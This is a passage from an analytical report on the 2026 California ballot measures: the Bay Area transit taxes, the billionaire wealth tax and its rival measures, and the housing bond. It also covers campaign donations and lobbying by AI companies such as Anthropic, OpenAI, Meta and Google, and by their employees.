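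Supporters replied that poorer residents would also lose the most if service collapsed. Transform's *Regional Transit Ballot Measure FAQs* pointed out that people who depend on transit have lower incomes than the general population. Someone without a car who loses an evening bus may have to pay for a taxi or give up a shift, and either could easily cost more than $150 a year. The regional measure also funds fare discounts and better access for people with disabilities.

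This reply shows that the sales tax could leave poor transit riders better off than no tax, but not that it was the best choice, since a gross receipts tax could have paid for the same buses. Poor households that rarely use transit also gain less, because they pay the tax and receive only indirect benefits such as lighter traffic.

The better defense of the sales tax was practical. The agencies' aid was running out, and a tax on large employers would probably have turned some of the campaign's business donors into opponents. Companies can also raise prices to pass part of a gross receipts tax on to customers, so their owners would not have borne all of it. Transform accepted the compromise. It said it would work to pass the regional measure even if the final bill lacked some of what it wanted, because otherwise the Bay Area would lose the service Transform had fought to protect.

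Business support brought conflicts of interest. The Palo Alto Daily Post noted that contractors such as Herzog, an early donor, would benefit from construction contracts paid for by the new tax. Because the tax mainly supports existing service, it may leave limited money for construction. Still, Herzog's possible gain is more direct than that of Meta, Anthropic or OpenAI, which could benefit from the taxes without having a transit agency as a customer.

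### The vote

Voters approved both taxes on November 3. In the early count that Maxwell reported the next day, Proposition H had about 72.5 percent of the vote and the regional measure 61.6 percent across the five counties. Organized opponents spent little against either tax. The San Francisco Republican Party wrote the official argument against Proposition H, and the San Francisco Taxpayer's Association wrote the one against the regional tax, according to the City of San Francisco's *Qualified Ballot Measures*.

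Proposition H had such a large lead that it would probably have passed without Anthropic's or OpenAI's money, though this was harder to judge in April. It is also unclear from the result how much of the lead the campaign created. Together the two companies gave $1 million to a side that faced almost no paid opposition, so a typical voter would have seen many more advertisements for the tax than against it.

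The choice to gather signatures, which allowed the taxes to pass with a simple majority, mattered more for the regional tax. On the early figures, the regional measure, which Meta supported, would have fallen about five percentage points short of a two-thirds requirement, while Proposition H, which Anthropic and OpenAI supported, would still have passed.

For the same reason, a constitutional amendment canceling taxes that passed with less than two-thirds of the vote would threaten the regional tax but not Proposition H. Maxwell's report on the transit measures gave no result for Proposition 43. On November 12, BART's directors welcomed the regional measure's "apparent passage" and expected it to provide $980 million a year for the region's transit agencies, according to Russell (2026), in *'The Bay Area has spoken'*. The percentages for both taxes are early, uncertified counts.

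## Housing, business and wealth taxes on the 2026 ballots

Besides San Francisco's transit tax, the 2026 ballots included several tax and spending measures. In June, San Franciscans voted on a tax tied to executives' pay. In November, Californians voted on a housing bond, a tax on billionaires' wealth, two measures written to defeat that tax, and the extension of an income tax on high earners. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave to the housing bond campaign. Neither has been identified as a donor to the campaigns for or against these tax measures, on which some of the richest people in technology spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

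### The housing bond

Under Proposition 1, the state would borrow $11.25 billion for affordable housing, according to Silicon Valley at Home (2026), a housing advocacy group. The California Secretary of State's official voter guide estimated that the money would subsidize up to 40,000 rental apartments, about 2,500 homes for farmworkers and about 1,200 beds for university students. It would also help up to 40,000 households buy homes.

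OpenAI and Anthropic each gave $500,000 to support the bond, half as much as Airbnb. Supporters had reported raising $15.3 million by October 22, according to the California Secretary of State, so each company supplied a little over 3 percent. No committee had formed to oppose the bond, so a $500,000 donation probably did little to change the result, and the companies may have had other reasons to give.

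The companies may have given to win goodwill in Sacramento. Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of the Legislature's two houses, Monique Limón and Robert Rivas, agreed in June to put the bond on the ballot. Legislative leaders influence which AI bills reach a vote, and the governor signs or vetoes them, so the housing gifts helped people with far more power over AI companies than San Francisco's mayor has. But builders, unions and housing groups gave to the same committee, and expensive housing makes it harder for any Bay Area employer to hire. Neither company appears to have explained its gift.

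### The billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of billionaires who lived in California on January 1, 2026. Service Employees International Union–United Healthcare Workers West sponsored the measure. The union wanted to fill a gap that federal funding cuts had left in the state budget, according to Governing's *Billionaires Fund Ballot Campaign to Block California Wealth Tax* (2026). Ninety percent of the money would have gone to health care.

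The tax was due in 2027, although billionaires could have spread it over five years at extra cost. It generally excluded real estate, pensions and retirement accounts, according to the official analysis from the California Secretary of State. The rate applied to all of a person's taxable wealth, not just the part above $1 billion, according to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*. The rate rose from zero at $1 billion to the full 5 percent at $1.1 billion, so someone with $1.1 billion in taxable wealth would have owed $55 million.

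Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) summarizes revenue estimates that differed by a factor of three. The union projected about $100 billion, as did a National Bureau of Economic Research paper that one of the measure's drafters co-wrote. A paper from Stanford University's Hoover Institution estimated about $30 billion, partly because nearly 30 percent of the tax base had already left the state. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office expected "tens of billions", which fits Hoover's figure better than the union's.

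The main dispute was over how much income tax California would lose if billionaires moved away. Hoover's paper estimated the measure's net value to the state at minus $38.9 billion, which implies about $69 billion in lost income tax. But the drafter's paper estimated that all of California's billionaires together pay about $3.2 billion a year in income tax, so they would all have to stay away for more than 21 years for the state to lose $69 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected a loss of less than $1 billion a year. By that estimate, the state would probably have come out ahead for decades, even if the tax had raised only $30 billion.

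### The two measures written to defeat it

Proposition 40 would have taxed financial assets, and anyone who left California after January 1 would still have owed the tax. Building a Better California, a committee whose largest donor is Sergey Brin, backed two rival measures. Proposition 41 would have required audits of programs funded by new state special taxes and barred new state taxes that fall outside California's existing spending limit. Proposition 42 bans new state taxes on personal property, including financial assets, and most retroactive taxes.

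If either rival measure, Proposition 41 or 42, received more "yes" votes than Proposition 40, courts could have blocked the tax even if most voters approved it. The two chatbot initiatives had contained a similar provision.

By November 9, Proposition 42 had 5,612,642 "yes" votes, and about 10.9 million people had voted on Proposition 40. To finish ahead of Proposition 42, the tax would have needed "yes" votes from 51.3 percent of them, more than a bare majority.

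### Who paid for each side

The Fair Political Practices Commission lists three transfers from Building a Better California: $158.5 million to the main committee against Proposition 40, $59.0 million to the one for Proposition 41 and $159.2 million to the one for Proposition 42. These went to separate committees, so they can be added together, for a total of $376.7 million. Newsweek reported that Building a Better California had raised more than $333 million in all, a lower figure that is probably older.

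The union and its committees supplied 98 percent of the $32.4 million raised to support Proposition 40. Other labor groups and a private donor put about $1 million into a campaign against the two rival measures. The tax's opponents raised about $388 million, nearly 12 times the roughly $33 million its supporters raised, counting the union's money once although it is listed three times.

The table shows how much the best-known opponents of the wealth tax had given. It draws on IVN's *Billionaires, Voter ID, Uber, and More*, the Fair Political Practices Commission's lists, and Quiroz-Gutierrez's *California’s billionaires just poured $40 million into blocking a wealth tax* (2026). Building a Better California also spent $17 million on three unrelated measures, including $1 million for the housing bond, so not all of its money went toward stopping the tax.

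| Donor | Connection to technology | Reported gifts |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder of Google | $102 million by August |
| John Doerr | Venture capitalist | At least $17 million by August |
| Chris Larsen | Co-founder of Ripple, a cryptocurrency company | At least $17 million by August |
| Ripple Labs | Cryptocurrency company | $5 million |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google | $3 million by April |
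| Peter Thiel | Venture capitalist | Amount not established |

Thiel was a top donor to the California Business Roundtable's committee. The committee gave only $475,000 directly to campaigns against Proposition 40, compared with $11.6 million for Proposition 43, the amendment on local taxes. His money therefore probably mattered more to the fight over local taxes.

All of these donors except Ripple Labs gave as individuals. Doerr and Thiel are investors, and a venture capitalist who owns part of an AI company does not speak for it. Schmidt no longer runs Google. Brin is the hardest to classify, because he co-founded Google, which now builds some of the most capable AI models, and remains a major shareholder. But he spent his own money to oppose a tax on his own wealth, so his gifts are weak evidence of Google's views on AI policy.

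The donors' personal stakes were large enough to explain their spending. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a Forbes estimate of $11.4 billion for Larsen's wealth. If all of it had been taxable, Larsen would have owed $570 million at the 5 percent rate, over 30 times the gifts in the table. Bloomberg estimated Brin's wealth at $304.5 billion in May, which would have made his bill about $15 billion. Brin had begun leaving California before the January 1 cutoff and might have owed nothing. But if he had owed the full amount, his $102 million would have been worth spending if it lowered the tax's chance of passing by even one percentage point.

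### Whether the AI companies stayed out

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta do not appear on the state's donor lists for the listed committees against Proposition 40 or for its rivals. Each list has room for ten donors but names five or fewer, so a company that had given one of these committees $10,000 directly should appear. The four companies are also absent from the union's list, whose smallest donor gave $10,000.

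A company could still have given directly to Building a Better California, since the lists name only that committee's top two donors. According to IVN's breakdown of the early months, eight individuals gave all but about $224,000 of the $77.8 million it covers, so any company gifts in that period would have been small. A company could also have given later, which the committee's filings, under number 1486767, would show.

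Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have taken a public position on Proposition 40. Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the state's largest teachers' union opposed the tax, while the California Democratic Party and the California Labor Federation supported it. Giving money to either side would have angered officials or groups whose support the companies might need on AI bills. The housing bond and the transit tax carried much less of that risk.

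Meta became involved through a deal with its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that was not a campaign contribution. Newsweek reports that the company disclosed the deal in October. Zuckerberg committed to stay in California for eight years unless circumstances changed materially. In return he receives nonvoting shares, which he can sell to pay a personal tax bill without losing control of the company.

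### What Amodei and Altman have said about taxing AI wealth

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for higher taxes on the rich while the union was trying to qualify its measure. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he proposed a progressive tax that could be general or aimed at AI companies' profits. He warned that if billionaires don't support a good version, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a ..." (Fortune, 2026).

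Amodei was more specific in June. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers, governments could pay for a basic income with "taxes on relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. His discussion of taxes there does not mention Proposition 40. Anthropic's own framework, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is vaguer. In it, the company calls for new sources of tax revenue if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, and says it is less certain about the right answers.

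Amodei's proposals would be easier than Proposition 40 on founders in his position. A capital gains tax normally applies when someone sells an asset for more than it cost, so a founder who holds $10 billion in shares and sells none would owe nothing under a higher capital gains tax, but would have owed $500 million under Proposition 40. A tax on AI companies would reduce the value of the founder's shares without requiring the founder to sell any. Amodei's choices are defensible, because shares in private companies are hard to value and sell.

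Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a more radical recurring wealth tax in his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. It would fall on companies and land instead of individuals' fortunes. Companies above a certain size would give 2.5 percent of their market value each year, in shares, to a national fund that would pay every adult citizen. A company worth $500 billion would give $12.5 billion in stock a year. Private landowners would pay the fund 2.5 percent of their land's value each year in cash. Letting companies pay in shares would avoid the shortage of cash that worried critics of Proposition 40.

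More recently, OpenAI warned of the same danger in its April 2026 policy blueprint, which described "power and wealth becoming more concentrated instead of more widely shared", according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026). The following month, its foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities adjust and to test ways of sharing AI's gains. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth (Fore, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, 2026). Such gifts may do a great deal of good, but unlike with taxes, donors rather than elected governments decide how the money is spent.

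Neither executive has to support every tax on the rich to be consistent. Someone who favors taxing AI profits can reasonably object to a one-time state tax that billionaires might avoid by moving. Proposition 3, the extension of the high-income tax, is a better test of their consistency. It was an ordinary progressive tax that also covered capital gains, which California taxes as income. Neither the executives nor their companies were among the ten largest donors to its main committee, the tenth of which had given $500,000. But the measure's supporters had about $80 million and no large opponent, so it had little need for their money.

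### San Francisco's tax on executive pay

San Francisco already charges an extra tax to companies whose highest-paid executive earns more than 100 times their median employee's pay. In June, labor groups asked voters to increase it through Proposition D, which is unrelated to the mayor's November charter measure of the same letter. Mission Local reported that rates for most affected businesses would rise to between 0.183 and 1.121 percent of their receipts in the city, or about $1.8 million to $11.2 million a year on $1 billion of receipts. The measure would also have calculated median pay across a company's whole workforce, not just its San Francisco staff, raising the ratio for companies with many low-paid workers elsewhere.

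Business groups responded with Proposition C, which would have exempted most businesses with up to $7.5 million in revenue from two city taxes and moved a planned increase in the executive pay tax from 2028 to 2027. Like the measures competing with the billionaire tax, it gave opponents something popular to campaign for. Mayor Lurie opposed both measures.

By May 7, a single campaign for C and against D had raised $4.1 million, compared with $1.7 million for D. Larsen had given $700,000 to the business side. Brin later added $500,000, according to Bloomberg's *Sergey Brin Funds Opposition to San Francisco ‘Overpaid’ CEO Tax* (2026).

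Google also gave company money, separate from Brin's gift in support of the same campaign. *Our state and local efforts to tax the rich* (2026), published by 48 Hills, a local news site that supported D, quotes an Institute for Policy Studies report that lists Google and Amazon among the business side's donors. The quoted passage gives no amounts.

Neither account names OpenAI or Anthropic. The tax may not have threatened them much, because AI developers pay their employees unusually well. At a company with median pay of $400,000, the top executive would have to earn more than $40 million a year before the tax applied. If the companies did stay out of the campaign, that is weak evidence of their position on business taxes in general.

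*Even Californians Are Saying No to New Taxes* (Finley, 2026), an opinion column critical of such taxes, reports that voters rejected Proposition D. The city's certified results would show the margin and the outcome of Proposition C.

### Whether money decides ballot measures

Early studies suggested that money could defeat a ballot measure but did little to pass one. De Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser (2011) argued in *Financing Direct Democracy* that this finding was misleading. Supporters tend to spend more when their measure is in trouble, so heavy spending in favor often accompanies defeat without causing it.

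The three researchers studied California propositions from 1976 to 2004. To separate cause from effect, they used instrumental variables, which are factors that influence campaign spending but should not otherwise affect the vote. They found that spending for a citizens' initiative substantially raised its chance of passing and that spending against it lowered that chance. Early polls on some of the measures supported this conclusion. If any of the factors also swayed voters directly, the estimates would be distorted.

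*Are Ballot Initiative Outcomes Influenced by the Campaigns of Independent Groups?* (Rogers and Middleton, 2015) avoids that problem with a field experiment involving about 18 percent of Oregon's households. Rogers and Middleton randomly chose which precincts received a political committee's mail in the state's 2008 election. The mail changed how people voted on the initiatives, but not whether they turned out. The results suggested that two initiatives would have passed without the campaign against them. This is strong evidence that campaigning can change a result, but it comes from one mail program, not a television campaign costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

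California's five tax measures in November 2026 only partly fit this research. The amounts below come from the Fair Political Practices Commission, and the results from Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026).

| Measure | Money for | Money against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 3, high-income tax | $79.9 million | No large committee | Passed |
| Proposition 40, billionaire tax | $32.4 million | $169.8 million | Failed |
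| Proposition 41, audits and limits on new taxes | $59.0 million | $33.4 million | Failed |
| Proposition 42, ban on wealth taxes | $159.4 million | $33.4 million | Passed |
| Proposition 43, limits on local taxes | $16.3 million | $9.3 million | Failed |

The side with more money won three times and lost twice. Proposition 41 is the clearest evidence that money doesn't decide the outcome, because Building a Better California spent $59 million on it and lost. The union had to spread its $32.4 million across three measures, so the spending gap on Proposition 41 was even larger than those totals suggest.

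Money could still have decided the billionaire tax. In the November 9 count, it was losing 52.9 percent to 47.1 percent, so fewer than 3 percent of voters would have had to switch sides for it to win a majority. In August, a University of California, Berkeley poll had found likely voters in favor, 48 percent to 41 percent. Support ended near its August level while opposition rose by almost 12 points, so most undecided voters seem to have turned against the tax. Heavy advertising could have had that effect, but undecided voters often vote no anyway, and *5 tax measures are on the California ballot* (Christopher, 2026) found that Californians tend to reject new taxes.

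Commentators disagreed about why Proposition 40 failed. Baig (2026), in *Prop. 40's failure points to the tax California already pays*, blamed a campaign that stoked economic fears and confused voters. Walters (2026), in *California's election featured a big showdown over taxes*, attributed the defeat to voters' long record of rejecting or limiting taxes. Walters's explanation doesn't easily account for Proposition 3, which the same voters approved, or for the Bay Area's transit taxes. Baig's is incomplete because some opponents, including the governor, did not need billionaires' money to oppose the tax.

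Kousser, who co-wrote the 2011 study, told CalMatters in the article that Lost Coast Outpost republished that the union made "an unforced error" by reserving nearly all the money for health care and leaving out other services that would lose funding if billionaires moved away. This design also gave the teachers' union little reason to help. The California Teachers Association put $60.5 million into Proposition 3, which gives schools and community colleges about 40 percent of its revenue, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

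Proposition 3 faced no costly opposition campaign, so its result does not show whether a tax on the rich could pass against one. It makes permanent an existing tax that was due to expire in 2031 and raises about $5 billion to $15 billion a year from high earners as a group. Proposition 40 would have taken tens of billions of dollars from a few hundred people at most, so each of them had far more reason to spend against it. Wealthy donors chose to fight the measure that would have cost them most, which partly explains why the two results differed.

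The donors' influence on which measures reached the ballot is easier to establish than their influence on votes. A petition notice from the California Secretary of State (2026) shows that a committee sponsored by Building a Better California paid to circulate the initiative that became Proposition 41. Proposition 42, which the same donors financed, passed with 51.3 percent and is now part of the state constitution. In August, fewer than a third of voters knew that the two rival measures existed. Advertising probably matters more for such little-known measures, because voters have few other sources of information about them.

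The union plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Because of Proposition 42, any new wealth tax will require another constitutional amendment.

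## State candidates, lobbying and employees' donations in 2026

State legislatures have passed most of the AI safety laws in force in the United States, so AI companies have strong reasons to care who is elected to them. Meta and Google funded groups that spent money on California's 2026 legislative races. AI companies also lobbied sitting lawmakers, and some of their employees gave large sums of their own money to candidates.

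### Meta's and Google's money in California's legislative races

In 2025, Meta gave $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California, the committee that later gave to the housing bond campaign. By February 2026, Meta had put a total of $65 million into that committee and the American Technology Excellence Project, which operates in several states, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). Meta said the groups were a response to a flood of overly burdensome state AI bills.

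Meta also gave $150,000 to the California Democratic Party and up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators of both parties. The gifts to legislators came to at most $118,000, less than 1 percent of what Meta gave its own California committee. California limits gifts to legislative candidates to $5,900 per election but does not limit independent expenditures (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026, *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle*), so the limit restrained very little of Meta's spending.

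Google and Meta each gave $5 million to another committee, California Leads. It spent $17 million backing moderate Democrats over more left-leaning ones, according to Wolffe's *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (2026). The two companies' $10 million equals 59 percent of that spending. California Leads said its corporate donors would not pick candidates or shape strategy, according to *‘Woke up the sleeping giant’* (2026). Filings can't confirm this. Even if it is true, a company that agrees with a group's aims has little need to choose its candidates.

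Grow California, the other large technology-backed group, spent $24 million. Its main funders were Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen and venture capitalist Tim Draper, neither of whom runs a major AI company. The two groups together accounted for 30 percent of all independent expenditures on legislative races, but more than half of their spending came from Grow California.

More than 50 bills to regulate AI were before the Legislature in the session that began in December 2024, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). The session ended in August 2026, so lawmakers elected that November could not vote on those bills. But campaign spending could have influenced the lawmakers who did vote, if they feared becoming targets. Josh Lowenthal, an Assembly Democrat who had written bills to regulate social media, said early in 2026 that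 the prospect of being targeted scared him.

The industry says it is advocating for itself like any other interest group. It has the right to do so, but few groups on the other side can spend on this scale. TechEquity, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, spent nearly $200,000 on state issue advocacy in 2025, about a hundredth of what Meta gave its California committee.

### What the campaign money achieved

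The spending probably mattered most in Assembly District 67, in Orange and Los Angeles counties. In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the November election, whatever their party. Ada Briceño, a labor leader endorsed by the state Democratic Party, was well ahead of Mark Pulido, another Democrat, in her campaign's own polling. Outside groups then spent $9.2 million in under eight weeks to attack Briceño and promote Pulido, Wolffe reported. Two cardrooms spent $500,000 to help Briceño. Pulido advanced to face a Republican and won in November.

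Briceño blames the money for the defeat. That explanation is plausible because Briceño started with the stronger endorsements and faced an 18-to-1 disadvantage in outside spending, though defeated candidates often blame money and internal polls can be skewed in favor of the campaign that pays for them.

Meta and Google paid for only a small part of that effort through California Leads. The group spent $1.2 million on Pulido, about 13 percent of the $9.2 million, according to *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California's Legislature* (2026), a CalMatters commentary by Crystal Zermeño of the advocacy group California Common Good. Grow California spent $4.1 million on the race. Any spending in the race by Meta's own committee would raise the AI companies' share.

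In November, at least nine business-backed Democrats won seats. One was Annalisa Perea, a Fresno city councilmember who had support from a Meta-funded committee, according to Wolffe's *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* (2026). According to political analysts in KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins*, the technology-backed groups mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. For a similar reason, Leading the Future's wins in Congress were weaker evidence of its influence than they appeared. The state wins are stronger evidence, because some of these Democrats had to beat other Democrats first, and District 67 shows that such a contest can be expensive and uncertain.

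In Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco, a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million backing a Democratic county supervisor. But Jackie Elward, a progressive Democrat with union support, made the spending a campaign issue and won.

The governor's race went worse for technology donors. Many had backed San Jose Mayor Matt Mahan, who finished sixth in the June primary despite $15 million in support. Two days after the vote, Smith (2026), in *Tech Bet Big on California*, called the industry the primary's clear loser. The Phoenix Project, the group critical of wealthy donors, has a good explanation for the difference, which is that the same sum has far more effect in a small race. An Assembly district has about 490,000 residents, so the $9.2 million in District 67 came to about $19 per resident, while Mahan's $15 million came to less than 40 cents per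 Californian.

### Lobbying, and the data center bills of 2026

Companies spend money on campaigns to change who holds office, and they lobby to change what officeholders do. Lobbyists meet legislators and their staff, supply arguments and propose amendments, often to a single clause that few voters would notice.

California's disclosure rules for lobbying are also looser. Businesses that lobby must report their total spending each quarter, but not how much they spent on each bill, as Ortiz and Johnson (2026) explain in *The data center backlash is here*. A company that reports $600,000 for a quarter in which it lobbied on six bills could have spent $100,000 on each or nearly everything on one. Reports covering July to September are also not due until after the governor's deadline for signing bills, whereas a ballot measure committee must report a large contribution within 24 hours near an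 election.

Piedmont Exedra reported that Google spent more than $3.5 million in 2025 on lobbying related to technology budget funding and generative AI. Its parent company, Alphabet, takes in that much revenue in about five minutes, so cost is unlikely to limit how much a company of this size lobbies.

In August 2026, seven bills to regulate data centers were moving toward approval in Sacramento. The public had turned against the facilities because of electricity bills, water use and strain on the grid. A Gallup poll in May had found that seven in 10 Americans opposed building them in their communities, and voters in Monterey Park had banned them permanently through a ballot measure. Companies that supported construction lobbied to stop or weaken the bills. Ortiz and Johnson name Amazon and Anthropic among them, but the biggest spender was Pacific Gas & Electric, a utility that sells electricity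 that data centers need. Earlier in the year, it had reported its second-highest quarterly lobbying spending since 1999.

Pacific Gas & Electric lobbies on many subjects, so its total for the quarter does not show how much it spent on data centers. Anthropic's and Amazon's totals likewise do not show what either company spent on any of the seven bills.

Changes to the bills' texts, such as the removal of a clause in the last week of August, would be better evidence of what lobbying achieved than a quarterly lobbying total. In 2025, four data center bills died or were weakened after the industry lobbied against them. For the seven bills of 2026, the Legislature's records show the amendments, the final votes and the governor's decisions.

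Anthropic's part in this lobbying is consistent with its support for AI safety laws. A company may reasonably want rules on testing models and oppose rules on a building's water or electricity use, because the two address different harms. But the data center bills could have raised Anthropic's costs without giving it an advantage over rivals that also need computing power. Its position on each bill would be a useful test of whether it accepts regulation it did not ask for.

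Anthropic reported spending $1.97 million on federal lobbying from April to June 2026, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage. The site also added up the reports of all ten organizations that lobbied for Anthropic and got $2.89 million. That total probably counts payments to outside firms twice, because a company's own report is supposed to include them, so the lower figure is safer.

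### What AI companies' employees gave in federal races

Federal committees must ask donors of more than $200 for their employer and occupation, so it is possible to search the committees' filings for a company's employees. Pho and Waldron (2026) did this for the news site Mission Local in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, using filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The table gives their main findings, but the exact sum that Anthropic employees gave to Public First comes from Transformer's compilation of the filings. Dream NYC was a committee supporting Alex Bores.

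| Recipient | Anthropic employees | OpenAI employees | Google DeepMind employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public First super PAC | $2,154,900 from 5 people | None reported | $250,000 from 1 person |
| Dream NYC | $790,000 from 1 person | $200,000 from 1 person | None reported |
| Guardrails Alliance | None reported | $205,000 from 2 people | None reported |
| Bores's campaign | $254,000 from 45 people | $86,000 from 16 people | None reported |
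| Scott Wiener's campaign | About $200,000 from 34 people | $93,000 from 17 people | About $19,000 from 4 people |

The largest employee donations at Anthropic went to the same side as the chief executive's, while the leading employee donors at OpenAI opposed the side that Brockman, the company's president, had funded. Zhao Li, a New York University professor who studies corporate political activity, told Mission Local that OpenAI's employees were not "blindly following what their employers are doing". Li suggested that people with scarce skills and secure jobs could disagree without much risk.

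Anthropic employees who gave to Bores averaged about $5,600 each and OpenAI employees about $5,400, out of a maximum of $7,000 for the primary and general elections combined. Since the companies' leaders backed opposite sides, shared concerns among people who work on AI explain the similar amounts better than instructions from an employer do.

These donors were a small minority of the companies' employees. By Transformer's count, people at Anthropic gave $5.29 million to candidates and groups connected to AI policy, including Amodei's $1 million. Five employees gave more than 70 percent of the rest, so the filings are much better evidence of the politics of a few rich researchers than of the staff as a whole.

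The method has other flaws. Filers sometimes name the wrong employer, one donor can appear under two versions of a name (as Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic does in Transformer's list), and federal records omit gifts to candidates for state office. In *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, Shultz (2026) also searched state databases and found that Brown had given $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn, a Republican running for governor of Tennessee. Brown had also given $250,000 to a Republican super PAC for Senate races, so even Anthropic's founders did not all give to the same causes.

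### How much Anthropic's staff gave to Public First

News reports differed on how many people gave to Public First and how much they gave. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* counted five employees besides Amodei and more than $2 million, and Mission Local reported $2.2 million. Accounts citing Bloomberg put the total at $1.26 million. The Stochastic Parrot found four donors and $2,149,900.

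The itemized federal filings show that the $1.26 million figure is too low. Peter Lofgren gave $999,900, Shauna Kravec $500,000, Jan Leike $400,000, Nicholas Joseph $250,000 and Adam Jermyn $5,000. These five employees gave a total of $2,154,900, which Mission Local rounded up. The Stochastic Parrot had searched only the 40 largest gifts from Anthropic employees, so it missed Jermyn's.

The timing suggests that the employees' donations helped fund the $3.3 million that Public First passed to Jobs and Democracy. Lofgren gave on June 8 and Kravec on June 11, about two weeks before the primary in which Bores was running, and Public First transferred the money around that time. With Amodei's gift, the five employees' donations came to nearly $3.2 million, almost enough to cover the transfer.

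### Xavier Becerra's campaign for governor

Paviour reports in *Anthropic employees donate $470K to Xavier Becerra in California primary's final weeks* that a dozen Anthropic employees gave about $470,000 to Becerra, a former California attorney general and US health secretary, in the last weeks before the June primary for governor. The limit was $39,200 per donor, and 12 gifts of that size come to $470,400, so the donors probably all gave the maximum or close to it. Anthropic itself could legally have given Becerra only $39,200.

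Mission Local reported that employees gave at least another $255,000 after the primary. That amount required at least seven donors. Together, the gifts totaled at least $725,000, more than the $500,000 the company gave to the campaign for San Francisco's transit tax.

Political strategists told Mission Local that technology donors were backing the likely winner. Rich Robinson, a veteran of Democratic presidential campaigns, said that Mahan's former supporters did not want to be "shut out of the Becerra administration". That explanation fits donors who switched to Becerra after Mahan lost, but it fits Anthropic's employees less well because many of them gave before the primary. Polls may already have favored Becerra by then.

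The governor's veto gives people at an AI company a reason to care about the race, but it is hard to infer from their choice of Becerra what policy they wanted. On May 29, Meta gave $245,000 to a committee supporting Becerra, while also funding groups that opposed state AI rules. Anthropic's employees had mostly supported candidates who favored such rules. Both could have expected Becerra to consider their views fairly, or one of them may have misjudged him.

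### Donations in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts gifts were much smaller but more closely connected to pending legislation. In August 2026, Anthropic employees gave nearly $10,000 to Ron Mariano, the speaker of the state House, and about $9,000 to Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs its budget committee. Lawmakers were negotiating AI rules that the company supported, according to NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026). Beale (2026) reports in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* that employees had given more than $64,000 to candidates and political committees in the state by late October.

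Massachusetts bars companies from giving to candidates and limits individuals to $1,000 per candidate each year, so Mariano's total required about ten people to give in the same month. The speaker and the budget chair have great influence over which bills pass, which makes them more obvious recipients for donors who want a bill passed than for donors simply supporting a local representative they like. The donors' addresses in the state's filings would show how many of them could vote for either man.

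### When employees' gifts can be read as the company's

Evidence that an employer encouraged a gift would matter most. A company cannot legally reimburse employees for political donations, but it could circulate a list of candidates, host a fundraiser or let managers ask their teams to give. Campaign filings would show none of this, but internal messages or statements from donors could, as they did for the dispute at OpenAI over Brockman's gifts.

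Anthropic's one open channel for organized giving is AnthroPAC, its political action committee, which had received $360,074 from employees by Transformer's count. Dozens gave exactly $5,000, the annual limit. Many others had made five payments of $416, for a total of $2,080. Each payment is about one-twelfth of $5,000, which suggests monthly deductions from pay. Employees choose whether to give, but the company's committee decides which candidates receive the money, so AnthroPAC's contributions can fairly be read as Anthropic's political choices.

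Seniority also matters, because a gift from someone who runs a large part of a company is better evidence of its leadership's views than a gift from a new engineer. Seniority at Anthropic is hard to judge from federal filings because the title "member of technical staff" covers a wide range of jobs. Leike, Kravec and Joseph have that title in Public First's filings, but AnthroPAC's filings list all three as managers. A manager's politics can still differ from the company's.

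Shared recipients are only weak evidence that a company directs its employees' donations. Anthropic funds the nonprofit allied with Public First, and said it gave because it wanted to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate", according to Axios (2026). Employees who gave to the super PAC evidently agreed with much of that aim. But a Google DeepMind engineer, Kate Woolverton, gave $250,000 to the same super PAC, and her gift would not normally be read as Google's policy. Anthropic's employees also gave to both Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, rivals for the Democratic Senate nomination in Michigan, which suggests they were not following a single company list.

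The companies and donors who have explained the gifts describe them as personal. OpenAI says that employees who donate "speak for themselves and not OpenAI", and its staff gave to both sides, which supports this. Alex Turner, a former DeepMind researcher, told Mission Local that he gave to Wiener partly because no laws require AI companies to tell the federal government about cybersecurity incidents. His explanation is credible because he had publicly resigned over the company's contract with the Pentagon.

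On this evidence, the gifts to Public First seem to reflect the views of a few wealthy researchers who agree with their employer. The Becerra gifts are harder to judge. A dozen people gave about the maximum within weeks, which suggests some coordination, but friends or colleagues could have arranged it without the company. The Massachusetts donations are the most suggestive of a link to Anthropic's own agenda, because they went to two powerful lawmakers during negotiations over rules the company wanted. Even there, the filings cannot show who proposed the donations.

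## After the election: political money and trust in the companies' claims about governance

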